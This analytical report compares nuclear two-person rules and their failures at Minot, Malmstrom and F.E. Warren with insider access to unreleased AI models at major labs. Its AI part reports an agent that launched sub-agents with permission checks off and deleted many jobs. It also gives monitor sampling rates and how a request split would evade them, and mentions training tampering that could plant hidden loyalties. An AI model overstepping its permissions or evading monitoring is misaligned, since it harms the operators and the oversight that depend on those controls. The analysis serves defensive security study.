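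Minot's mostly good inspection record is weak evidence against this account, because the inspections revealed little about how an ordinary crew worked on an ordinary day. Since 1996 its bomb wing had passed six nuclear surety inspections and failed one, in 2003. Raaberg found no trend in these results that pointed toward the incident. Welch replied that the inspections had become too narrow to show whether a unit was ready. A separate Air Force study, the Blue Ribbon Review, found that units could know their inspection dates up to 18 months ahead and put forward their best people.

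The board's explanation is the stronger of the two. Early hitching, spot checks and paper signs had all become normal before August 2007, and one careless crew can't account for habits at two bases. The board's account would also explain why Raaberg saw no similar erosion in Minot's missile wing, which had kept nuclear weapons as its main job.

It is harder to show that declining attention to nuclear weapons at the Pentagon led to the mistakes at Minot. Welch had once led the Strategic Air Command, so he may have been inclined to see its abolition as a cause. Barksdale's munitions crew worked through the same national decline and still did its job properly. The decline probably made such a failure much more likely, while local supervision determined where it happened.

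### Dismissals, recommendations and new rules

The Air Force fired the commander of Minot's munitions squadron within days. In October it relieved three colonels: Bruce Emig, the commander of Minot's bomb wing; Cynthia Lundell, who led its maintenance group; and Todd Westhauser, who led the operations group at Barksdale (Baker, 2007, *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*). Emig and Lundell had taken over only that June, so they had inherited most of the habits that caused the incident.

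By February 2008 the Air Force had removed seven leaders, and 13 people had faced action under the military's criminal code. It had temporarily withdrawn nuclear certification from about 90 people while it determined who was involved, and later restored it to many of them. Air Combat Command stopped the ferry flights and withdrew the Minot bomb wing's nuclear certification. The wing regained it in March 2008 after passing an inspection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008).

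The Defense Science Board made 16 recommendations, and only four of them concern procedures and inspections:

1. A wing commander must approve any movement of nuclear weapons, or of missiles that can carry them, outside the storage area.
2. Crews must record serial numbers and sign a formal document whenever such missiles change hands outside that area.
3. Bases must not store nuclear weapons in the same building as other munitions, including missiles with dummy payloads.
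4. Inspectors must test everything a unit would have to do to prepare its full share of the nuclear bomber force.

Ten more recommendations are meant to restore attention to the nuclear mission, mostly through senior posts, dedicated units and training. They include a new assistant secretary of defense for nuclear matters and a rotation in which one B-52 squadron at a time would concentrate on nuclear work. The last two call for national leaders to affirm the importance of the nuclear deterrent and for a mechanism to preserve the lessons.

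Raaberg's own recommendations were more practical. He wanted loading crews to check payloads, a single schedule that only a few people could change, and a radiation test for every missile leaving the storage area. The radiation test is especially appealing because its result doesn't depend on what the crew believes or what somebody wrote on a whiteboard.

The Air Force quickly revised its storage and labeling rules. An instruction dated 17 January 2008 banned bases from storing nuclear weapons in the same structure as non-nuclear ones, including training shapes and empty missiles. It also required placards on every non-nuclear item, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A team sent for dummy missiles shouldn't find a warhead in the same building, though a wrong schedule could still send the team to the wrong building.

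The same instruction gave one person the duties of both munitions accounting officer and weapons custodian. Combining the roles makes it clearer who is responsible for the weapons but removes a chance for two officials to compare their records. By spring 2008 the Air Force had carried out 41 of roughly 128 recommendations from the various reviews.

### The Taiwan shipment and the new command

In 2008 the Pentagon discovered that the military had mistakenly shipped nose-cone parts for missiles to Taiwan in 2006, another serious failure to keep track of nuclear-related equipment. Gates presented the findings of an investigation into the shipment on 5 June 2008 (U.S. Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon*, 2008).

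The Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley, resigned that day. According to an official account from Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, Gates ordered them to. The Air Force also disciplined another 15 officers, including six generals, over the Taiwan shipment. The most senior people to lose their posts over Minot alone had been colonels. The shipment had happened a year before the bomber flight and in a different part of the system, which made it much harder to treat the flight as an isolated lapse.

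In October 2008 the Air Force announced a new organization, Global Strike Command, to take charge of all its nuclear bombers and missiles, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. This went further than the Defense Science Board had recommended. The board had considered putting all the Air Force's nuclear forces under one subordinate headquarters, but feared that such a large reorganization could delay fixing the problems.

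### What later reviews found

The Defense Science Board's 2011 review, which criticized the Air Force for running the PRP too cautiously, also examined the wider corrective measures. By Kristensen's account, it found that units handling nuclear weapons had resumed giving them special attention, but that the organizations supplying and supporting those units had not fully done so. The Air Force had not replaced munitions hoists more than 40 years old. Requests for engineering help with reentry vehicles, which carry missile warheads back through the atmosphere, had risen from 100 in 2007 to 1,100 in 2010.

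The board found that inspections had become so frequent that units no longer had the time or resources to fix the faults inspectors identified, and that pleasing an inspection team could compete with being ready for the mission. Some Air Force leaders wanted to keep inspecting heavily until they had restored a "zero-defect culture", but the board recommended a gradual return to the 18-month schedule used before Minot, with extra inspections only for units that had failed or showed a worrying trend.

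Kristensen doubted that a zero-defect force had ever existed and thought inspectors should concentrate on finding and correcting faults. He also noted that the board did not detail how much the extra inspections had improved the units' skills. More inspections might not have prevented the Minot incident, because the crews skipped the checks during a routine job with no inspector present.

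## When both people fail together

The two-person rule gives strong protection only if the two people's failures are mostly independent, meaning that a lapse by one doesn't make a lapse by the other more likely. At Minot they were not independent, because the whole team believed the same wrong schedule. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Even a few such failures can cancel most of the protection a second person adds.

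### The arithmetic of shared failures

As a hypothetical example, suppose each member of a two-person team fails to stop a wrong act 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each person's failures have a cause that affects both people, such as a misleading checklist or a night without sleep. These shared failures happen 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or 10 times in 10,000. Each person's remaining failures happen 0.009 of the time, and they coincide by chance 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or 0.8 times in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, so the pair is 11 times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests. A third person with the same weakness barely helps, as these failure rates per 10,000 wrong acts show:

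| Share of failures with a common cause | Two people both fail | Three people all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |
| 25% | 25.6 | 25.0 |

In the 10 percent row, adding a third person prevents about 7 percent of the joint failures, while halving the shared causes prevents about 45 percent. An organization that can afford a third team member might therefore do better to spend the money on making the first two less alike.

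Nobody knows which row a real team belongs in. An observer would have to watch about 9,000 wrong acts to see ten joint failures at a rate of 11 in 10,000. Engineers have the same problem with machines, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators use backup systems. They can rarely measure independence, so they often assume it, and the assumption has proved badly wrong. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jet over the Indian Ocean. In 1996 a software fault shut down the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket, milliseconds after the same fault had shut down its identical backup. Machines with nothing else in common can also fail together because the same people maintain them. Maintenance staff once left the seals off all three engines of a Lockheed airliner.

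### Sagan's argument that more people can mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials hurried to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. He gave three reasons:

- Each new guard is another possible insider, and one insider may be able to defeat the whole force.
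- People who share a task may each do less of it because they expect the others to take up the slack. Sagan calls this "social shirking".
- Managers who feel safer may take bigger risks, for example by running more dangerous facilities.

Downer illustrates the first reason with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on any one of its engines. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent per flight. With four, it rises to 3.9 percent, because the added risk of explosion outweighs the benefit of more spare engines.

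Whether a second person reduces the risk of sabotage depends on how much damage one person can do alone. A second person makes sabotage harder if the saboteur needs their cooperation. But if a saboteur can deceive or overpower their partner, each additional person admitted to the room adds risk, because any of them could be a saboteur.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance but pointed out that there are no public data on how strongly. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, so it falls but never reaches zero.

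Even Sagan's version supports having a second person. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, then by his numbers two guards are 84 percent effective, compared with 75 percent for one and 83 percent for three. With Bunn's change, five guards are best, at about 92 percent.

Bunn also noted that a small force, unlike a large one, may not have enough people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Bunn proposed settling the question with mock attacks designed by people from outside the guard force. These would give only limited evidence about shirking, since guards who know they are being tested have a reason to stay alert.

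*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the force grew. In an earlier version of the paper, shirking alone wasted guards without making security worse in the long run, though it aggravated the insider problem. That result depends on assuming that each guard's effectiveness levels off above zero, however large the force grows. Risk-taking alone did not cause a backfire either, but it left the system with so many facilities to protect that a few infiltrators could do serious harm. The simulated force did much better when managers expanded their capacity to supervise as they added guards.

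George Apostolakis, in a reply that Ghaffarzadegan summarizes, doubted that extra guards are true backups, since each may be unable to do the whole job. The Air Force's requirement that each partner be able to detect a wrong act addresses this objection for two-person teams, but it does not help when both partners understand the task and have the same bad habits.

### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four officers were at the center of a ring that passed answers by text message, in one case with a photograph of a classified answer. Evidence from phones showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

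The Malmstrom cheating case eventually implicated 100 officers. An investigation ordered by Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led Global Strike Command, reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79, including some officers who had only known about the cheating and kept quiet. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). If the wing had paired them at random, about one crew in six would have had two officers from the 79.

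The officers were supposed to report each other for conduct like cheating on tests, but for two years nobody did. If each of the 79 had an independent 1 in 20 chance of speaking up in that time, the chance that all of them would stay silent was about 2 percent. A common reason for silence is much more likely. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force's civilian head, said, "If one person had spoken up, this could have been very different." Cheating on a test is much less serious than misusing a missile, and Wilson said the leak had never put the weapons at risk.

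The officers didn't need the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders sometimes based promotions on the scores alone, so officers felt they had to get 100. The Air Force had responded to scandals in 2007 and 2008 by tightening inspections and demanding perfection from crews that were already short of people. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigation team, writes in *A year later* that many current and former officers told him the tighter inspections had helped motivate the cheating.

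Supervisors were part of the problem too. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* describes a survey in which 60.2 percent of respondents agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew of improper behavior. "Improper behavior" could include things less serious than cheating, and the investigators concluded that no commander had known about the specific cheating at Malmstrom. They also found evidence that instructors at the training base in California had taught students to expect help on tests.

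Wilson thought the scandal would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center. *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a thesis by an Air Force officer, instead blames decades of neglect of the missile force. The evidence from the training base favors the thesis, because the four can't have created an expectation that new officers already had when they arrived. But the four may well explain how the cheating spread so far.

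Wilson found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but he relied on focus groups and on asking each crew member about compromised tests. Anyone who had cheated had good reason to deny it. When reporters asked about forensic checks at those bases, he replied that no evidence had led investigators there.

The Air Force removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders, and the wing commander resigned, although none of them had cheated. The shared failure also reduced the Air Force's readiness, because crews from the other two missile bases had to help staff Malmstrom's launch centers for some time.

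### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

An Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times (2018) describes a drug ring among airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The base's missile wing operated a third of the country's 400 Minuteman III missiles. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD.

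The ring operated undetected for months. One member first took LSD in the summer of 2015, and a group of members took it at a state park in February 2016. The alleged leader, Nickolos Harris, had set rules for a gathering, starting with "No social media at all." In March 2016 a member posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, and investigators used it to find the rest of the ring. Harris received 12 months in jail. Another airman deserted to Mexico, then turned himself in and received 13 months.

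Drug testing could not have exposed the LSD use, because the Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard tests in December 2006 after years of finding very little of it. That was a reasonable way to save money, but it left the same gap in every airman's test, so testing both members of a team, or testing them twice as often, would have found no more LSD. The lifetime ban on people who had used drugs that could cause flashbacks also helped little, because it relied largely on users admitting their drug use.

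Nobody accused the airmen of taking drugs on duty, and the Air Force said that several checks ensured people were sober when they reported for work. The records do not show how soon before a shift any of them had taken LSD. The partners' shared secret matters as much to the two-person rule as the drug does, because an airman who reports his partner for a security violation has to consider what the partner might report about him.

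### Sleeping officers and open doors

In 2013 the Air Force punished two launch crews, four officers in all, for breaking safety rules by leaving a control center's blast door open while one officer slept. Officials said such violations had happened many more times undetected, according to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*.

In one case, at Minot in April, a crew member admitted to having done the same thing numerous times, according to KSL. In the other, at Malmstrom in May, a maintenance worker came in, saw that the crew's deputy commander was asleep, and reported it, according to the Washington Free Beacon. The deputy at first denied it, but later confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie.

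In the second case, the person who should have corrected the deputy was also her superior and was equally at fault. Both officers gained from the breach, since one got to sleep and the other didn't have to get up to work the door. The two-person rule offers little protection against a violation that suits both people. An outsider who gained nothing from the breach reported it at the first opportunity.

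### The dispute over the zero codes

Missile crews slept on duty long before the rules allowed it, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later researched nuclear command. In a March 2015 paper, he writes that the Air Force ignored this violation of the two-person rule for years. His account of how the rules changed is part of a dispute about the locks on the missiles.

Blair (2004) first claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the codes meant to keep crews from launching Minuteman missiles without authority had been set to eight zeros. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had believed that working locks were in place. By Blair's account, every crew knew the code, and its launch checklist included confirming that the panel still showed zeros.

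The Air Force denied this in a 2014 document for Congress, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. It added that a launch requires commands from two separate control centers and codes that neither center stores, according to Commonplace Facts (2020).

Blair answered with Air Force records. According to a technical manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command installed new panels that needed a code from outside the control center, and the 1978 manual includes a step for entering a different code. According to the command's official history for 1977, it wanted to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept", which meant "removing the launch enable code" from the control center.

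That history is strong evidence that crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles before 1977. The all-zeros setting is slightly less certain, because Blair infers that the normal setting was also used for launch from a missing step and from his own and other officers' memories. The Air Force flatly contradicts him, but his account is more convincing. He says the Air Force's document describes the later procedure as if it had applied throughout the 1970s and never mentions the change.

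If he is right, the main barrier to an unauthorized launch for about 15 years was people: the two officers in a center, and the crews in other centers who could refuse to join in or could block the command. The new codes protected against the possibility that all of them would fail together. The codes also saved money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for each, and it let officers nap to compensate. But a surviving crew could no longer launch, even with good reason, unless it received the message containing the code.

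### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the evidence for the remedies comes from single cases or other industries. Nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar missile units with and without these remedies.

Mixing teams makes it harder for partners to develop a private arrangement. Suppose four of 190 officers are willing to conspire. If they can choose their partners, they can form two crews of conspirators whenever they like. If the schedule pairs officers at random, the chance that a given crew has two conspirators is about 1 in 3,000. Downer notes that airlines flying twin-engine aircraft over wide oceans follow a similar rule, under which different people must do the same maintenance job on each engine. He also cites experiments in which backup systems with different designs failed together less often than identical ones, but more often than independent ones would have.

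Random pairing would have helped much less with the cheating at Malmstrom, because so many officers took part. Borrowing partners from another missile base might not have worked either, because officers from both bases had gone through the same school. A partner from a different profession shares fewer habits but may not recognize a wrong act. Mixed teams are also harder to schedule, and partners who rarely work together coordinate less easily in an emergency.

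Separate chains of command deal with the case of the deputy whose superior told her to lie. If the second person has a different boss, the first can't threaten that person's career, and a commander who wants a problem hidden has to persuade another commander. This arrangement requires a second set of supervisors and slows decisions when the two commands disagree. It can also encourage the shirking Sagan described, with each command assuming the other is checking.

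Outsiders exposed all of these violations, but mostly by luck. The Malmstrom investigators were looking for drugs when they found test answers, and the ring at F.E. Warren was discovered because of a careless video. Deliberate inspections should find more violations, especially if inspectors arrive unannounced and watch routine work. But inspections take staff time on both sides, and Lowther's account of Malmstrom shows that they can do harm. If every finding damages someone's career, crews will concentrate on making sure inspectors find nothing.

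Protected reporting means that people who promptly admit a mistake, or report someone else's, don't suffer for it. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 DULL SWORD reports from 2009 to 2013, including some intentional violations of the rules, as evidence that nuclear safety was poor. The same list shows that people did report problems, about 300 a year, yet nobody at Malmstrom reported the cheating. Perhaps people are more willing to report a faulty hoist than to report a friend. Protection weakens discipline because some people who broke a rule will go unpunished. Limiting it to honest mistakes reduces that harm, but a frightened lieutenant may not trust a commander to decide which mistakes were honest.

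Almost immediately after the investigation, the Air Force stopped recording test scores and marked each test only as a pass or a fail. It later replaced the monthly test with an extra session in a launch simulator, where, Lowther reports, crews could make mistakes without losing their duties. These changes remove the reason the Malmstrom officers gave for cheating. However, commanders learn less from pass/fail marks, which don't distinguish an officer who scored 91 from one who scored 100. Simulator sessions also need equipment and instructors.

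Lowther returned to the three missile bases after a year, interviewed more than 50 people and found marked improvement. His findings are encouraging but not strong evidence, because he had helped investigate the scandal and gives no measure of whether cheating had fallen. The wider reforms, most of them unrelated to tests, included $160 million for the missile force and 1,102 new posts across Global Strike Command. Some experienced launch officers worried that a new commander would move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War.

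## Who can reach unreleased AI models, and what limits them now

AI companies often use their newest models internally for research, coding or running other systems well before the public can use them. This internal deployment may last a few weeks before a launch, or the model may never be launched. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that it had no current plans to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which outsiders could use only by invitation. Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

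Internal use can begin before testing ends. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of retired commitments, includes a rule that applied until October 2026. The officer responsible for the company's safety policy could allow temporary internal use of a new model before the audit of its behavior was complete, and usually would. The first users may therefore have access to a model when the company knows least about it.

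### What staff can do with an unreleased model

Someone who copies the weights can run the whole model on other computers, where the company can't filter or log its use. An inventory would show that a warhead had been stolen, but not that weights had been copied, because the originals are still there. The company also can't recall the copy.

An insider can also misuse a model without copying it. Many safeguards on public models are classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a company document, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5 had identical weights, but Fable 5 had broader classifiers. An employee who can use a model without classifiers can get help that the public can't.

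Staff who work on training can change what a model learns by altering its data or the rewards that shape its behavior. A malicious change might give the model a hidden loyalty or a weakness that only the person who made the change knows about. Honest mistakes suggest that such a change could go unnoticed for a while. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several misconfigurations caused some training runs to train on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

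Finally, an employee can use a model as an agent, which carries out many steps of a large internal task with little supervision. rud.is describes a case in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because of the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nothing suggests the employee meant harm, but a malicious employee could have used the same gap in monitoring.

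### Which jobs need which access

AI companies don't usually publish lists of who can reach what. The work itself suggests a rough division:

| People | Access their work needs | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who run the computing clusters | Administrative control of machines that hold weights | Copy the weights or turn off logging |
| Training staff | Permission to change training code, data and rewards | Alter the model's behavior |
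| Researchers who study a model's internal workings | Tools that read the numbers inside a running model, sometimes the weights | Copy the weights if the tools expose them |
| Safety testers, including outside ones | A version with reduced safeguards | Get dangerous help from the model |
| Most other employees | Ordinary use, including agents | Direct agents at internal systems |
| Data-labeling contractors | A chat window or rating screen | Use the model for other purposes |
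| Data center staff at cloud companies | The machines, but not the model | Tamper with the hardware |

Few of these people need access to the weight files. A safety tester can get the model's answers through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). Far fewer people may therefore be able to steal a model than to misuse it without copying it.

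That second group can be very large. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through the platforms the company uses to collect human feedback, The Next Web reports. That is about three-quarters as many people as were in the PRP in 1990. Outside vendors did all the vetting, however, and Anthropic later acknowledged that one of them could probably have hired someone seeking a biological weapon.

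The bioweapon classifiers were off on those platforms for the whole period. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had the 133 million exchanges reviewed by another model, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. It is unclear how many of the 50,000 could reach an unreleased model, but at least one was exposed through those platforms.

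### How Anthropic protects its weights

Anthropic was an early supporter of two-person approval. In a 2023 statement on securing advanced models, it recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason, and get it for a limited time. Anthropic's nonbinding 2024 plans applied this to model weights and added a hardware security key. In 2025 it listed two-party authorization among the measures in its ASL-3 standard, the stronger of the two sets of protections it uses.

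According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources. As described there, the rule doesn't require the approver to watch what happens next, whereas a technician in a no-lone zone has a partner for the whole task.

The company lists nine other main controls. Only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights, staff with special privileges in its cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour, and operations on sensitive resources fail if requested from an unapproved network. Other controls limit how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about half an hour at a gigabyte per second, but would need more than two days at ten megabytes per second. The limit gives other people time to notice and intervene, as the timer on a missile squadron's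 launch vote does.

None of the ten controls is a background check, and Anthropic doesn't promise one in its safety policy, though it may well check new employees, as many employers do. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether two-party approval has a known weakness.

In late August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes are improvements, but the first also shows that some people still had standing access three years after the company had recommended that nobody should. The company's progress is hard to judge because the announcement doesn't give the number of accounts before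 or after the reduction.

### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

The PRP concentrates on the people with the most access to nuclear weapons. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Skill is not part of the definition, so even a mediocre engineer who maintains those systems would count as sophisticated.

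Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", people working for a foreign government willingly or under pressure. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which it called a minor revision. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and put the standard into effect for the first time.

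The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the standard was partly meant to stop a model from helping many people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought many people were more likely to get such help through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats a public model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. Second, the other danger was a model that could automate AI research, and there Anthropic worried mainly that the AI itself would sabotage the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

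The first reason is weaker than it looks. A single thief who publishes or sells the weights can give many people an unguarded model, and nobody can fix a leaked copy the way a company can fix a jailbreak. Having fewer potential thieves does make a theft less likely, but missile crews are also few in number, and the Air Force still applies its controls to them. The second reason was more persuasive for the models of 2025 than it is for models that outsiders might want to steal to speed up their own research.

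The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* interpreted Anthropic's promise to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams as covering any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. In the discussion, a commenter on Anthropic's side doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. The critic replied that what mattered was how many people could reach the machines, physically or digitally, whether or not they were authorized. If Anthropic counted those people as sophisticated insiders, it would be excluding employees of other companies, some of them competitors, from that promise, and few readers of the policy would realize this.

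The critic seems right about the wording, since access to "systems that process model weights" describes which machines a person can reach rather than what that person is permitted to do. How much this matters depends on how many cloud employees could get usable weights out of those machines. Neither side had a reliable count, and they did not reach agreement.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and stopped listing fixed controls for each future level of capability, but it kept the exclusion for sophisticated insiders. The February risk report states that defending against them would take more security investment than the company had yet made. According to rud.is, the August report still excludes them.

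The July 2026 edition of the policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require internal limits and monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendation on its own, because it fears falling behind less careful competitors.

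The timing is tight even for the measures the company does plan. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly reach that threshold as soon as early 2027. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders. A broad effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering has a target date of 1 July 2027, which could be months after its systems reach the threshold. Both dates are goals that the company can change.

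### How much internal use anyone watches

Anthropic already has AI models read some of its staff's AI use after the fact. These monitors look mainly for misbehavior by the AI. A separate security system looks for outside attackers and malicious employees. The AI monitors could still catch an employee who asks a model for something dangerous, as long as they read the conversation. rud.is gives the sampling rates for the period up to July 2026:

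| Internal traffic | Share the monitor read |
|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and use of tools | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic involving tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Suppose an employee spreads a forbidden project over 100 requests of a kind sampled at 0.2 percent. If the samples are random, even a perfect monitor would have only an 18 percent chance of being given any of those requests to check. That chance would reach 50 percent at about 350 requests. Anthropic expanded its monitoring in August to cover most other internal work by agents, so the chance of detection has probably improved.

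Reading every transcript wouldn't be enough if people didn't act on the results. In February, a monitor that covered over 90 percent of employees produced about 10,000 alerts a week. Software filtered and summarized the alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test, the monitor caught 91 percent of 187 artificial attacks, but the test did not include the software that filtered its alerts. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, later spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August.

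Claude's coding tool asks employees to approve many of its commands before running them. Anthropic found that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. The crews at Minot skipped their checks for much the same reason.

### RAND's five security levels

Companies often describe their security using a scale from 2024. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues devised it for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from RAND, the research organization where Iklé once worked. Each security level (SL) describes the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

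| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One expert, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

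SL3 is the first level whose examples of attackers explicitly include insiders, such as disgruntled employees. At the two highest levels, a company must also expect a government to recruit or coerce its staff. The most urgent steps Nevo and colleagues recommend include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and setting up a program to detect insider threats.

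ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse because they share a number. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, which is similar to SL3, but it excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, so it offers less protection against insiders than SL3 even if it works as intended. Other companies may not be doing better. According to rud.is, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 report that no leading developer, including itself, could yet withstand sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers. Anthropic has an interest in saying this about other developers, because it makes its own gap look normal, but it has no obvious reason to admit its own weakness falsely.

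### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's most specific public promises come from a June 2024 statement, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. More than one person must approve access to the research storage that holds sensitive weights. An internal service manages these approvals and gives people only the access their work requires. The research network can send data only to approved destinations. OpenAI also uses several methods to detect theft but keeps them secret.

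The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets security requirements for models with "High" capability in a dangerous area. The company must base access on a person's job, log and review that access, and require more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. For "Critical" capability, a higher category, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. Safeguards during development matter for insider risk because only staff can use a model in the months before its release.

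The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels instead of listing particular controls. It recommends SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4 for automated research. The September 2025 edition also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities.

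An outsider can check a specific control more easily than a security level. An auditor could ask OpenAI for its last 100 approvals and see whether two people signed each one. To confirm that Google DeepMind had reached SL3, someone would have to judge how well its whole system would withstand a million-dollar attack. But a company can carry out every control on a list and still be easy to steal from. None of the three companies' safety frameworks makes a background check a condition of access to weights. Anthropic names a group of insiders that its promises don't cover. OpenAI and Google DeepMind name no such group, which makes their promises look broader, but Anthropic may only have been more candid.

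### The Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic planned to let a limited number of companies test it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

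Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (quoted in The Next Web) and that it had no evidence the access had gone further.

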